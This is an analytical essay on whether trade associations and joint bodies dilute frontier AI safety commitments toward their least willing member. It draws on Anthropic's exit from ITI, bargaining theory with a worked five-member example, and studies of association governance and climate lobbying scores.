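# Do industry associations dilute frontier AI safety commitments toward the weakest member?

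## Trade associations, AI safety commitments and the question

Trade associations are bodies that competing firms fund to speak and lobby for them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, belong to several, and some of these companies have also made safety promises together. In September 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large technology association in Washington, because ITI was urging Congress to drop three chip-export bills that Anthropic supports. According to Axios' *Scoop*, ITI replied that its members held a "broad consensus" against the bills. Anthropic's dues had been helping to pay for lobbying against bills it supported.

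A common worry about joint bodies is that the weakest member, the one willing to accept the least safety obligation, sets the group's position. That would be dilution, meaning a joint position or promise weaker than most members would accept on their own. But the member that pays the most, the majority, or the association's staff might decide instead. ITI's reply fits the majority explanation at least as well as the weakest-member one, since by ITI's account most members disagreed with Anthropic and there was no dilution.

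### How associations work and who pays for them

Firms join trade associations voluntarily and pay dues, which cover staff, research and lobbying. *Why Trade Associations Matter* (Lawton, Rajwani and Minto, 2018) describes how more members bring more money but also more interests to reconcile, and how broad associations may over time become narrower or be replaced by narrower ones. In the United States, most associations hold 501(c)(6) tax status, which is for non-profit business leagues and allows them to lobby.

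Associations seldom publish what each member pays, but some members do. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* puts the consulting firm's dues to ITI at $250,000, with about 18% of that going to lobbying. A directory entry, Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council*, lists fees of only $3,000 to $25,000 and total revenue of about $20.5 million in 2021. Those fees seem too low to fit that revenue. An ITI vice president told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the association represents 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*), and 80 firms paying the directory's top fee would bring in only $2 million. Accenture's figure looks much closer to what a large member pays. Google's and Nvidia's dues are not public, and without them no one can test whether money decides ITI's positions.

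Typically, an association's board sets the general line, committees of members' policy staff discuss particular bills, and the association's employees write the letters and meet legislators. Boards don't represent all members equally. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had people from Amazon, Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar on its board in September 2026, with Amazon's representative as vice chairman, according to its *Board of Directors & Executives*. The Executive Council of TechNet, a network of technology executives, chose a venture capitalist as its chair in June 2026.

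Staff probably play a larger part in setting positions than the organisation charts suggest. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* describes a monthly committee on federal policy and lobbying for "member-endorsed positions", but doesn't state how many members must endorse one. In 2025, TechNet's state team worked on 808 bills. Its eight regional directors and one deputy, helped by hired lobbyists, covered an average of about 90 bills each. No membership could debate that many bills individually, so staff must often apply a general position to a new bill and tell members afterwards. TechNet sends members a weekly report.

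Associations rarely publish the rules they use to settle a position when members disagree. ITI's "broad consensus" evidently does not mean unanimity, since Anthropic was a member and disagreed. The Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group, gives its corporate partners neither a vote nor a veto, according to its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*. Staff therefore make the formal decision, although a partner can presumably still stop paying. A member's size may matter more than any written rule. Lawton and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that the interests of an industry's largest firms drive most association activity, and suggest that these firms can push their own agendas on the rest.

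Firms put up with this because associations give them information about new laws, expertise they lack in-house, a place to coordinate without raising antitrust concerns, and allies. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, in a dispute over military use of its models, ITI wrote to the department to object. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted that the letter did not name Anthropic. ITI, TechNet, CCIA and a fourth association then filed a court brief on the company's side. Lee (2026) found in *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* that two other groups, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, made no statement. Anthropic left ITI about six months after the brief was filed.

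Companies do not rely on a single association for all their political work. The software maker Adobe, for example, lists more than two dozen memberships. Large firms also lobby for themselves. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's own programme for the 2028 election. A company with that kind of access loses less by quarrelling with its association than a start-up would.

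### The joint bodies in AI

The general technology associations include many kinds of business besides frontier developers. ITI's members include chipmakers, cloud providers and application developers. The member that would accept the least AI safety obligation may therefore not build frontier models at all. CCIA, founded in 1972, also challenges laws in court. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that make business software. *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024) reported OpenAI's entry in July 2024. The Canadian model developer Cohere is also a member, and its legal director took a seat on BSA's board.

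Membership lists change, and some sources for them are better than others. AppleInsider's *Feds call Anthropic supply chain risk, tech companies aren't happy about it* is the source for Microsoft's membership of ITI. Meta's membership of CCIA and the list of Chamber of Progress's funders come from two Wikipedia articles, *Computer & Communications Industry Association* and *Chamber of Progress*. Both are weaker evidence than an association's own list. The table covers the six developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a separate safety body. A developer missing from a row may still be a member of that association.

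| Body | Developers known to belong | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Anthropic until September 2026 | Reuters and AppleInsider, March 2026; Axios, September 2026 |
| TechNet | Anthropic | TechNet, undated announcement |
| CCIA | Amazon, Google, Meta | CCIA, September 2026; for Meta, Wikipedia, December 2025 |
| BSA | Microsoft, OpenAI | Chon, July 2024 |
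| Chamber of Progress | Amazon, Google, Meta (as funders) | Wikipedia, undated |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum, December 2025 |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum has the same tax status as the lobbying associations, but says in *Our mission* that it does not lobby. Its output is mainly technical. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five longer reports, on topics such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The line between this work and influencing policy is not very sharp, as the Forum's *Publications* also lists five comments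 to government bodies and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, while Association Insight's *TechNet* puts TechNet's revenue a year earlier at about $15.8 million. Each of the Forum's six member companies has one person on the board, and four of those six people hold titles in policy or public affairs. Expert working groups contribute to the Forum's briefs, which it presents as the shared thinking of its members.

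The Forum also sets membership requirements that a general association has no reason to impose. Under the criteria in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a firm must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to three years of funding. These requirements limit how weak the weakest member can be, provided that existing members enforce them.

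Companies choose whether to sign a one-off letter, so no signatory has to accept a position it opposed. In July 2026 a group of technology companies signed a letter supporting open AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reports that Cohere signed late, and Axios reports that Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign directly. Political committees, which raise money for candidates, may stand alone or belong to an association, as TechNet's do. Companies that share one narrow interest can also set up a permanent body for it. The AI Alliance, for example, has started an association to promote open-source AI, with Platinum, Gold, Silver and start-up memberships.

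### What a safety commitment is

A frontier AI safety commitment is a developer's promise to look for dangerous capabilities in its models and to act on what it finds. A company can make one alone by publishing a safety framework, which sets out its own rules for testing and response. A joint commitment is a promise that several companies make in the same words. In the best-known example, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, the signatories promised to write individual safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual parts of a framework. The developer names the risks it worries about, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one and could otherwise enable serious harm. Every Forum member has published such a framework.

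The shared wording leaves each company a lot of room, since it can set thresholds high or low and test thoroughly or quickly. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, counts paying outsiders who find security flaws as part of meeting the company's promises to monitor models after release. Another signatory could meet the same promises by other means, or barely meet them. So the strength of a joint text has to be measured separately from the strength of what companies do under it.

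### Three claims and the weakest member

Critics of industry associations tend to combine three separate claims. The lobbying claim is that associations press for weaker law than most of their members want. The commitment claim is that joint safety commitments match what the weakest signatory would accept. The conduct claim is that membership makes a firm behave worse than it would have outside. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, an association might fight a safety bill that most members would have accepted, while the same members' testing improved each year.

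All three depend on who counts as weakest. The smallest member often doesn't, because a start-up may not mind a law that applies only to the largest developers. A bill's loudest opponent may run careful tests and object to one badly drafted clause. The member that pays the most could have strong or weak safety commitments. An isolated company isn't necessarily weak either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, describes Anthropic as the odd one out in nearly every AI policy dispute, and on the chip bills Anthropic wanted the stricter law. The weakest member can also change with the subject, since a developer might accept outside testing but refuse any new legal liability.

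Sometimes one company fills these roles, which makes a case hard to interpret. Nvidia is one of ITI's largest members by any commercial measure, and it sells the chips that the export bills would restrict. If its view and ITI's were identical, that could be because the weakest member decided, because the biggest firms decided, or because Nvidia happened to agree with everyone else.

A weaker rule is also not always less safe. Flynn told the Senate that a legal duty to track exported chips would make foreign customers more suspicious of American technology, and that if allied countries do not adopt the same controls, their firms can sell to American adversaries anyway. Those arguments deserve an answer on their merits. Anthropic, for its part, sells no chips, and supporters of the bills want to keep advanced chips away from Chinese AI laboratories, some of which compete with Anthropic.

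### What would count as evidence

The useful records for testing the lobbying claim are those the association did not write, such as a company's own letter to a legislator. It is dilution if the association fought a provision that most members accepted in their letters, but not if those letters raise the same objections as the association's or if one strict member was overruled by the others.

Companies often stay silent, which makes their positions hard to determine. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Meta and Microsoft individually, alongside ITI, TechNet and NetChoice, as supporters of a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, all ITI members by March 2026, are not on the list. They may have disliked the bill, had no view, or found it convenient to let ITI speak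 for them. In the last case, ITI's position would be a better guide to what they wanted than their public silence.

Drafts would be the best evidence on whether associations dilute commitments toward the weakest member, because they could show a provision disappearing after one company objected. Without drafts, one can compare the final text with what each signatory was already doing. If the least careful signatory already met every commitment, that supports the claim. If it had to publish its first safety framework to comply, that counts against it. Even when the commitments match the weakest signatory's existing practice, the others can still do more.

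Testing the conduct claim requires comparing firms that joined with similar firms that stayed out, over time. Comparing members and non-members at a single point would mislead, and could make the effect of membership look either worse or better than it is. A firm with a poor record may join a group for respectability, whereas the Forum's entry rules favour firms that already have a safety record to show.

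Competition could produce much of the same pattern without any association. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so it has reason to test less, promise less and want lighter laws whether or not it belongs to an association. If competition is the whole explanation, standards should slip among members and non-members alike when rivals release new models. If membership has an effect, a firm's position should change when it joins or leaves, or what it supports alone should differ from what it supports jointly.

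Associations might even counteract competitive pressure. Lawton and colleagues note that they let firms coordinate with less antitrust risk. Rivals could therefore use one to agree on a minimum level of testing that none would risk adopting alone. These effects are hard to separate in AI because six of the leading American developers belong to the Forum and few comparable firms are outside it.

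## What bargaining theory predicts

The claim that the weakest member decides closely resembles an idea from the study of treaties called the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to Arild Underdal, a political scientist who wrote in 1980 about fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Underdal argued that where every significant party has to agree, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Treaties and trade associations differ in many ways, but both need independent parties to agree on one text, and the reasons the law fails for some treaties apply to associations too.

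The law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every party it applies to, and that each party judges the options only by its own payoff. Underdal also assumed that parties consider each measure separately, without trading it for something else. For companies, the assumption about payoffs looks the shakiest, because rivals care about each other's costs. A frontier developer that already runs expensive tests may like a joint code partly because a competitor would have to start paying for them too.

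The law sets an upper limit on what a group can agree to, but the group need not adopt whatever its weakest member likes best. Underdal narrowed the law further in 1998, adding that only indispensable parties have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for instance, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. Companies can likewise publish a joint commitment without a company that objects, unless that company's absence would make the commitment pointless.

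### Where the law stops applying

The law depends on the group's decision rule. Unanimity is common, but many bodies vote. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those used in practice. Governments evidently seek consensus in many cases where they could vote. Trade associations may do the same, so a majority rule in an association's bylaws wouldn't prove that its members ever outvote each other.

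The reversion rule, which determines what applies if the members fail to agree, matters just as much. Underdal assumed that each party would go back to deciding for itself, but often an existing arrangement continues. In that case, unanimity lets the least keen party block a new measure, but it also lets the keenest party block the repeal of one already adopted.

The sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 show the difference. Any of the five permanent members could, in principle, have vetoed the sanctions. Once they were in force, lifting them took a new vote, which any permanent member could also veto. A supermajority rule can have a similar effect. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, it takes a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species or to remove the ban. Just over a third of the votes can therefore keep a ban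 in place.

Whether an AI safety code would have this protection depends on how easily companies can leave it. If a company can withdraw easily, it decides for itself again after a failed negotiation, and the keenest member's veto over repeal gives little protection. Members of a treaty organisation such as the European Union cannot leave nearly so easily.

A unanimity rule can also preserve old positions, whether they are strict or lax. When circumstances change, a policy may stop suiting most members, but it stays as long as one of them still prefers it. Fritz Scharpf, who studied West German federalism and the European Community in the 1980s, called this the joint-decision trap. An association that once agreed to oppose all licensing of AI models could be stuck with that position for years after most of its members had changed their minds.

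Unanimity can also defeat the less ambitious side. At the European Union's treaty conference of 1996–97, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. Treaty changes needed every government's consent, which the group could not get. Hovi and Sprinz stress that the Court kept its powers because of this unanimity requirement.

In Tsebelis's (2000) more general theory, the least ambitious party has no built-in advantage. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement a change requires. Tightening or loosening a rule becomes harder as veto players become more numerous or their views move further apart. A veto player whose view lies between those of two others makes no difference, because it will accept any change that both of them accept. For Tsebelis, whether stability is good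 or bad depends on what one thinks of the existing policy.

Groups can escape deadlock by changing their voting rule. In 1987 the European Community's member governments, which had been blocking each other under unanimity, moved towards qualified majority voting. Under that rule, a proposal needs more than a simple majority, but no single government has a veto. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and the single market was complete within five years.

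### Five members write a safety code

Suppose an association has five members who want a joint safety code, and a single number measures how strict it is. The members want a strictness of 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each is named by its number. There is no code at present, which counts as 0. Each member prefers whichever of two options is closer to its own number. Member 2 pays 10% of the dues, member 4 pays 50%, member 6 pays 20%, and members 7 and 9 pay 10% each.

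Under unanimity the code ends up between 2 and 4. No member wants less than 2, so all would agree to go at least that far. Member 2 will accept up to 4, because 4 is as far above its preference as having no code is below it. The weakest member therefore limits the code but does not necessarily get the code it wants. Members 4, 6 and 7 could give up their vetoes without changing the result, since their preferences lie between those of members 2 and 9.

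The procedure determines where the code lands between 2 and 4. Tsebelis shows that whoever can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has a large advantage. If member 2 makes the offer, the code will be 2. Any other member could offer 4, or slightly less to make sure it is accepted.

The order of voting can matter too, which is another limit Hovi and Sprinz put on Underdal's law. Suppose the members vote on a code of 3 and then, if that fails, on a code of 2. Member 2 can reject the code of 3, knowing that the others will take 2 over nothing. If they vote on the code of 2 first, member 9 can reject it and wait for the code of 3, which member 2 will then accept. An association employee who sets the agenda could therefore affect the result without having a vote.

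Majority voting gives a code of 6. Three members want 6 or more and three want 6 or less, so no other number can win a majority against it. If votes are weighted by dues, the code is 4. Members 2 and 4 together have 60% of the votes and will reject anything higher, while everyone except member 2 will reject anything lower.

| Decision rule | All five members | Member 9 leaves | Member 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
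| Unanimity | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
| Simple majority | 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| Votes weighted by dues | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Three of the five members want a strictness of at least 6, so a code of 4 would be dilution. But an outsider could not tell from the code alone what had caused it. The members might have needed everyone's consent and settled on the strictest code member 2 would accept, or they might have deferred to the member that pays half the bills. Critics who conclude from a weak joint text that the weakest member had a veto have not ruled out the second explanation.

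A member's departure would give better evidence. If member 2 left, the remaining four could agree on anything from 4 to 8 in an association that works by unanimity, while the code in the dues-weighted association would stay at 4. If member 4 left instead, taking half the budget with it, the dues-weighted code would rise to 6 and the unanimous one would still be between 2 and 4.

However, a stricter code among fewer firms is not obviously safer, because it no longer covers member 2, the company least interested in testing. Whether four firms at 8 are better than five at 4 depends on what that company does next.

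### Paying, staying and leaving

Members that dislike their association's position can leave or argue for a different one. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice takes time and may fail, but a credible threat to leave gives it more force. Hirschman also warned that when exit is easy, the members that care most about quality may leave first, and they are often the ones that would have complained most effectively.

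The table supports this for only one of the rules. When member 9 leaves a majority-rule association, the code falls from 6 to somewhere between 4 and 6, because the remaining members split two against two over anything in that range. Under the other two rules, member 9's departure changes nothing because its preference did not limit the code.

Member 9 could still have been protecting an existing code. Suppose the association decides by unanimity and had adopted a code of 8 before member 2 joined. All the other members would rather have 7, and only member 9's veto prevents the cut. If member 9 resigns in protest at the association's lobbying, it gives up that veto, and the others can cut the code to 7.

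The force of a member's threat to leave depends partly on how much it pays. Member 4 would take half the association's income with it, while member 9 would take only a tenth. An association may therefore drift towards the views of its largest payer even if its bylaws give every member one vote.

Mancur Olson's work on collective action helps explain why associations depend on such members. If an association defeats a costly law, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the others pay, especially in a large group where its own contribution makes little difference. Olson's answer, as Streeck and Hassel (2002) summarise it in *Interest group organization*, is that associations also offer "outside inducements" that they can reserve for members. Trade associations' information and expertise are examples. A firm that expects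 to gain a great deal from the lobbying itself has more reason than most to pay even without these inducements.

Membership is therefore poor evidence of agreement, particularly for a company that belongs to many associations. For *Are EU Business Associations Governable?* (2000), Greenwood and Webster interviewed senior staff at 50 business associations in Brussels in 1998. They report that some of the most politically active multinationals held as many as thirty memberships. A British drinks association had joined a European leisure association, where nobody had a competing interest, and found it a good way to get its views adopted.

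Greenwood and Webster think that easy access to other channels weakens associations, because members who can lobby officials directly have less need to compromise with each other. Many European associations had a reputation for "lowest common denominator" positions. Olson's reasoning also predicts that firms will prefer small, specialised groups, where fewer firms share the benefits and free riding is easier to control. A small group of similar firms would also need to dilute its positions less. Streeck and Hassel note that a broad association's common position must look diluted to individual members because it combines so many different interests. A member who sincerely complains of dilution may therefore be describing an ordinary compromise.

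### The same five members and a bill

Lobbying on a bill differs from writing a code because the association usually can't choose how strict the bill is. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill of strictness 10, and the alternative is no law. Members 6, 7 and 9 prefer the bill because it is nearer to what they want, while members 2 and 4 prefer no law.

If the association needs unanimity, it takes no position, since some members will veto support and others will veto opposition. With majority voting, it supports the bill by three votes to two. If votes are weighted by dues, it opposes the bill by 60% to 40%.

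Under unanimity, member 2 can use its veto to keep the association quiet, but it can't make the association oppose a bill that three other members want. The simple theory that the weakest member decides therefore wrongly predicts opposition here. An association that opposes a bill over a member's dissent, as ITI did with the chip-export bills, is not following unanimity, and the weakest-member theory does not explain its position.

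One important exception is when the association took its position before anyone dissented. If all the members once agreed to oppose such laws, and dropping that position also takes unanimity, a single member can keep it in place, much as one permanent member of the UN Security Council could keep the Iraq sanctions in force. The value of a case like ITI's as evidence therefore depends on whether the position is older than the disagreement. A member can also disagree without using its veto, for example because it wants the others' support on something else.

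An association's opposition to one bill is also weak evidence of what sort of law it would accept. In the example, a member supports a bill only if it is less than twice as strict as the member wants. At a strictness of 7, every member except member 2 would prefer the bill to no law, and the dues-weighted association would support it with 90% of the votes. Above 12, even the majority-rule association would oppose a bill. So an association might support a moderate bill one year and fight a strict one the next without any change in its members or their views.

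If member 9 leaves, the majority-rule association splits two to two and takes no position, so the bill might lose the association's support because a company that wanted stricter law resigned. In the dues-weighted association, member 9 was only helping to pay for lobbying against the bill, and its departure removes a tenth of the money.

An association that needs unanimity will have nothing to say on the bills its members disagree about. This is a serious drawback for a body meant to speak for them, and members may start to wonder what they are paying for. There is also a theoretical case for majority voting. In *Group Talk*, Libgober and Li (2024) model a group of firms that want a new policy more than the official who decides on it does. Each firm has some evidence about whether the policy is a good idea. If the firms lobby separately, the official may ignore them all, because they would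 ask for the policy whatever their evidence showed. If the official knows that an association speaks only after winning a vote of its members, the official can infer something about their evidence from its support.

In one numerical case, the official starts out undecided and must become 70% sure before acting. Each firm's evidence is right 60% of the time, and the firms want the policy if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Firms lobbying separately cannot persuade the official, however many there are, but an association of 12 that votes by simple majority can, because its support raises the official's confidence to about 71%. In the model, the best voting threshold approaches one half as an association of like-minded firms grows.

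Libgober and Li acknowledge that some real associations require near-unanimity, and a higher threshold can make sense when members' interests differ and some might not vote honestly. Their argument also depends on the official knowing the rule. A legislator who hears that an association has a "broad consensus", but not how many members agreed or how the association counts them, can't draw the same conclusion.

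### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out the association's staff. *The Organization of Business Interests* (Schmitter and Streeck, 1981) describes associations as caught between two sets of demands. They have to offer members enough to keep them paying (the logic of membership) and offer governments enough to keep their access to officials (the logic of influence). Members want an association to repeat their views, while officials prefer one that can moderate its members' demands and make a deal.

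For AI safety law, this could work in either direction. An association whose members dislike a bill may propose amendments rather than oppose it outright, because legislators would otherwise stop inviting it to meetings. Its public position would then be more favourable to the bill than its members are. But Streeck and Hassel point out that professional staff want the association to have a secure income, since their jobs depend on it. The staff may therefore avoid upsetting a member that pays half the dues, even if the other four members would outvote it.

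Schmitter and Streeck report that some association presidents lead in name only and leave the decisions to their managers, though nobody can establish how many. In a substantial number of American associations, members do not even appear to have control. But business executives are used to giving orders to people like association staff, and may treat them as subordinates. Staff probably have the most freedom on matters that no large member is watching.

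The example also doesn't measure how much each member cares. Member 4 might have only a mild preference for no law, while the bill could decide whether member 9 stays in business. Counting members or dues doesn't capture this difference. In practice, a member with a lot at stake will send more people to the committee and call the association's president, and a member that hardly cares may go along with what the first one wants. The member with more at stake could therefore win under any of the three rules.

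Members can also trade. Member 2 might accept a code of 6 if the others agreed to lobby for something it wanted more, such as faster permits for data centres. Underdal recognised that payments or pressure could move a reluctant party. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the most reluctant member. The other governments compensated its allies until it stood alone, and it eventually gave way even though it still had a veto. An association that deals with dozens of subjects has many more chances to make such trades than a body set up to write one safety code.

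A single scale of strictness is a simplification, because a safety code covers testing, security, publication and much else, and the member that is weakest on one of these may be fairly strict on another. Members may also agree on wording that each can interpret differently. All five could promise "appropriate" testing before releasing a model, with member 2 intending very little and member 9 a great deal. Such a promise could pass under any decision rule, so readers could not tell from its text who had the power to decide.

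## Studies of who sets association positions

Bargaining theory can't settle which decision rules trade associations use or which members tend to win under them. Associations are hard to study because many keep even their membership lists secret. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026), the largest attempt so far, combines tax filings, bylaws, dues and lobbying records to describe 1,695 American associations. The paper is still a draft, and its results could change.

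### Votes, dues and board seats

American associations submit their governing documents when they apply for tax-exempt status. Egerod and colleagues asked the tax authority for the documents of a random sample of 328 associations and received 112 sets. Most of these associations give their members equal votes. 46% give each member one vote, 22% have some non-voting members but treat all full members equally, and 9% put every member on the board with one vote each. Another 10% weight votes by members' investment or resources. In 6%, the board chooses its own successors and other members have no vote.

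For most of the missing associations, the tax authority replied that it had no documents. Whether it had them seems to depend partly on when the association began, so the percentages may not hold for American associations in general. The percentages also mainly describe who elects the board, not how the board settles its position on a bill. An association could elect its board by equal votes and then require consensus on every bill, or let its staff decide the position.

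Where votes depend on money or size, the rules often limit the advantage. The US Chamber of Commerce offers local chambers two model rules. One gives each member a single vote, and the other gives members votes in proportion to what they pay, up to ten. In 1993, a bankers' association gave its 40 largest institutions four representatives each and most of its smaller ones two or three.

Dues are much less equal than votes. Of about 1,000 associations with usable data, 87% charge some members more than others. In the median association, the highest dues are nearly four times the lowest, and the gap tends to be wider in associations with bigger budgets. But the highest payer typically pays only about a third more than the next highest, so a member that pays half the dues, like member 4 in the five-member example, must be rare. Most well-funded associations depend on a group of large payers and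 could probably survive losing any one of them.

Large firms also hold more of the board seats. Egerod and colleagues matched board members to publicly listed companies and found that firms with a seat had more than eight times the assets of other listed firms in their industry. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to lobby the federal government themselves. The matching was cautious and linked only 4% of leadership records to a listed company in the median association. Many of the other seats belong to private companies, local chapters or other associations, which the comparison does not cover.

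Giving every member an equal vote doesn't produce a board that resembles the membership. Small firms may not stand for election, may lack staff to send, or may prefer to vote for a large company that officials will listen to.

### When a firm that lobbies joins the board

A board seat doesn't prove that a firm has influence, so Egerod and colleagues examined what happened after a firm that lobbies the federal government joined an association's board. They used associations without such a firm to estimate how likely each association would have been to lobby if the firm had never joined, then compared this estimate with what the association did.

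Associations became more likely to lobby, but mainly when the new firm was large for its industry and the board had low turnover, meaning at least one company kept reappearing on it over four years. In associations with high turnover, a large firm's arrival made no difference. Unequal dues made no clear difference either. When associations were matched to lobbying records by a second method, however, large firms had more effect where dues were steeply tiered, so it remains unclear whether dues matter.

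The test measures only whether an association lobbies, not which side it takes. An association that starts lobbying after Google joins its board might be asking for stricter rules, looser rules or a tax credit. It might also have decided to lobby first and then recruited a board member from a firm with lobbying experience. Still, the result is a reason to look at who has sat on an association's board for years, which may matter more than who pays slightly higher dues.

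Staff often outlast board members. In 51% of associations, at least one chief executive was still in the job six years later, while only 17% ever kept half their board members that long. A company may keep its seat for longer than these figures suggest by replacing one representative with another. Even so, a chief executive who has outlasted most of the board is well placed to shape new members' understanding of the association's established positions.

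Lawton and colleagues' claim that the largest firms drive most association activity draws on an older study that followed 148 major industry associations over time. Associations spent more when the profits of their industry's four largest firms fell, but their spending had no relationship with the profitability of the industry as a whole. The natural explanation is that large firms use the association when they are in trouble. But spending doesn't show what position an association took, and smaller members might also want to fight a new law that hurts the four largest firms.

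Egerod and colleagues also describe a case in which a board overrode its members. In 1962, the board of the US Chamber of Commerce supported President Kennedy's bill to lower trade barriers but opposed its proposed aid for firms and workers hurt by imports. About 1,000 delegates debated a resolution endorsing this position at the annual meeting. Many opposed further tariff cuts and complained that the resolution gave them no vote on that question. The delegates rejected the resolution twice. The board then called a third vote, and the resolution passed, though one delegate complained that the room was only half full.

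Even if the delegates had rejected the resolution again, the Chamber could still have supported the bill. A board member pointed out that a 1960 resolution in favour of freer trade would still apply, and that the Chamber would lose only its right to oppose the aid. The default position therefore favoured the board. The Chamber went on to lobby hard for the bill, while its usual ally, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), took no position. If the Chamber's most protectionist members had held a veto, the Chamber would have taken no position either.

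### Issues that few members follow

Most association positions get far less debate than this. In *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*, Albareda Sanz and Fraussen interviewed leaders of more than thirty groups whose members are organisations, such as national business federations, consumer groups and charities. They classified the issues these groups deal with as particularistic, controversial or unifying.

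On a particularistic issue, a small subgroup wants something and the other members have little interest. Leaders consult the subgroup and often bypass everyone else. One leader said there was no point in sending a position to members who would find it irrelevant.

A controversial issue would create winners and losers among the members. Leaders bring the opposing members together. If the members still can't agree, the leaders either delete the disputed point or report both views. Deleting it leaves the association silent on that point, as unanimity theory predicts.

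Unifying issues, on which all members agree, are the most common, largely because association leaders prioritize them. An association can therefore appear united while avoiding the questions that matter most to its industry.

Association leaders often treat members' silence as consent, whatever the issue. One leader estimated that 30% to 40% of members, mostly the larger or richer ones, could afford to take part in setting many of the group's positions. Members with less money are more likely to stay silent, even on issues important to them. In a broad technology association, an AI safety law that applies only to frontier developers could easily become an issue that matters to only a few members. Those few developers would then set the position among themselves, and hundreds of other members would appear to support it.

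### Scoring climate lobbying

Climate policy is the best place to look for a gap between associations and companies, because researchers have scored both on a common scale. Most of the scores come from InfluenceMap, a London think tank whose database, LobbyMap, covers more than 1,000 companies and 330 associations. Its analysts collect public evidence such as consultation responses, company reports and social media posts, and compare it with the original aims of government bodies and the guidance of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. They give more weight to managers' statements, formal consultation responses and recent evidence, according to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*.

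The scores become grades from A+ to F. A company's overall grade also takes account of its associations' scores. According to InfluenceMap's *Industry Associations*, an association counts for more if the company has a seat on its board. Anyone comparing a company with its associations has to use the company's own score, because the overall grade is partly based on the associations' scores.

In *Trade Associations and their Climate Policy Footprint* (2017), InfluenceMap assessed the 50 associations it considered most influential on climate policy and found that 44 opposed it and six supported it. Five of the six represented renewable or advanced energy. The sixth, the Confederation of British Industry, had moved from opposition to broad support over a decade. These results do not establish that associations misrepresented their members, since an association of coal companies could oppose climate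 policy with every member's approval.

The latest European scores, in InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU's Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025), cover nearly 200 companies and 80 associations. The share of companies whose lobbying fully matched the scientific benchmarks rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, while the share of associations rose from 2% to 12%. The share of companies that opposed climate policies fell from 34% to 13%. Counting partial support, 52% of companies were supportive in 2025, up from 24% in 2019, although InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025) gives the 2019 figure as 27%.

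Associations can evidently change. Of 23 major European associations with grades for both years, 19 improved, two stayed the same and two got worse. The table gives some of the results.

| Association | Whom it represents | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurelectric | Electricity industry | C | B- |
| European Round Table for Industry | Leaders of Europe's largest companies | D+ | C+ |
| European Chemical Industry Council (Cefic) | Chemical companies | D | C- |
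| European Steel Association (Eurofer) | Steelmakers | D- | D+ |
| FuelsEurope | Oil refiners | E+ | D |
| BusinessEurope | National business federations | E+ | D- |
| Confindustria | Italian industry | D | D- |

InfluenceMap attributes the gap to a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which associations represent the few members that oppose climate policy most strongly. The comparison can't establish this by itself, because the 200 companies are a sample of European business, not the membership of the 80 associations. If the sample contains many electricity and consumer goods companies and the associations mostly represent heavy industry, the associations will look worse than the companies even if each association represents its own members perfectly.

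The grades also depend on InfluenceMap's choice of benchmark. An association that supports carbon pricing but wants a slower or cheaper version will lose marks, even if its objections are sound and all its members share them, so a low grade is not proof of dilution. InfluenceMap describes its work as objective and says it takes no position on government policy, but it also hopes that publicity will push companies towards climate science, and it scores support for ambitious policy as the desirable result. This is no reason to reject the scores, because InfluenceMap's evidence is public and others can check it.

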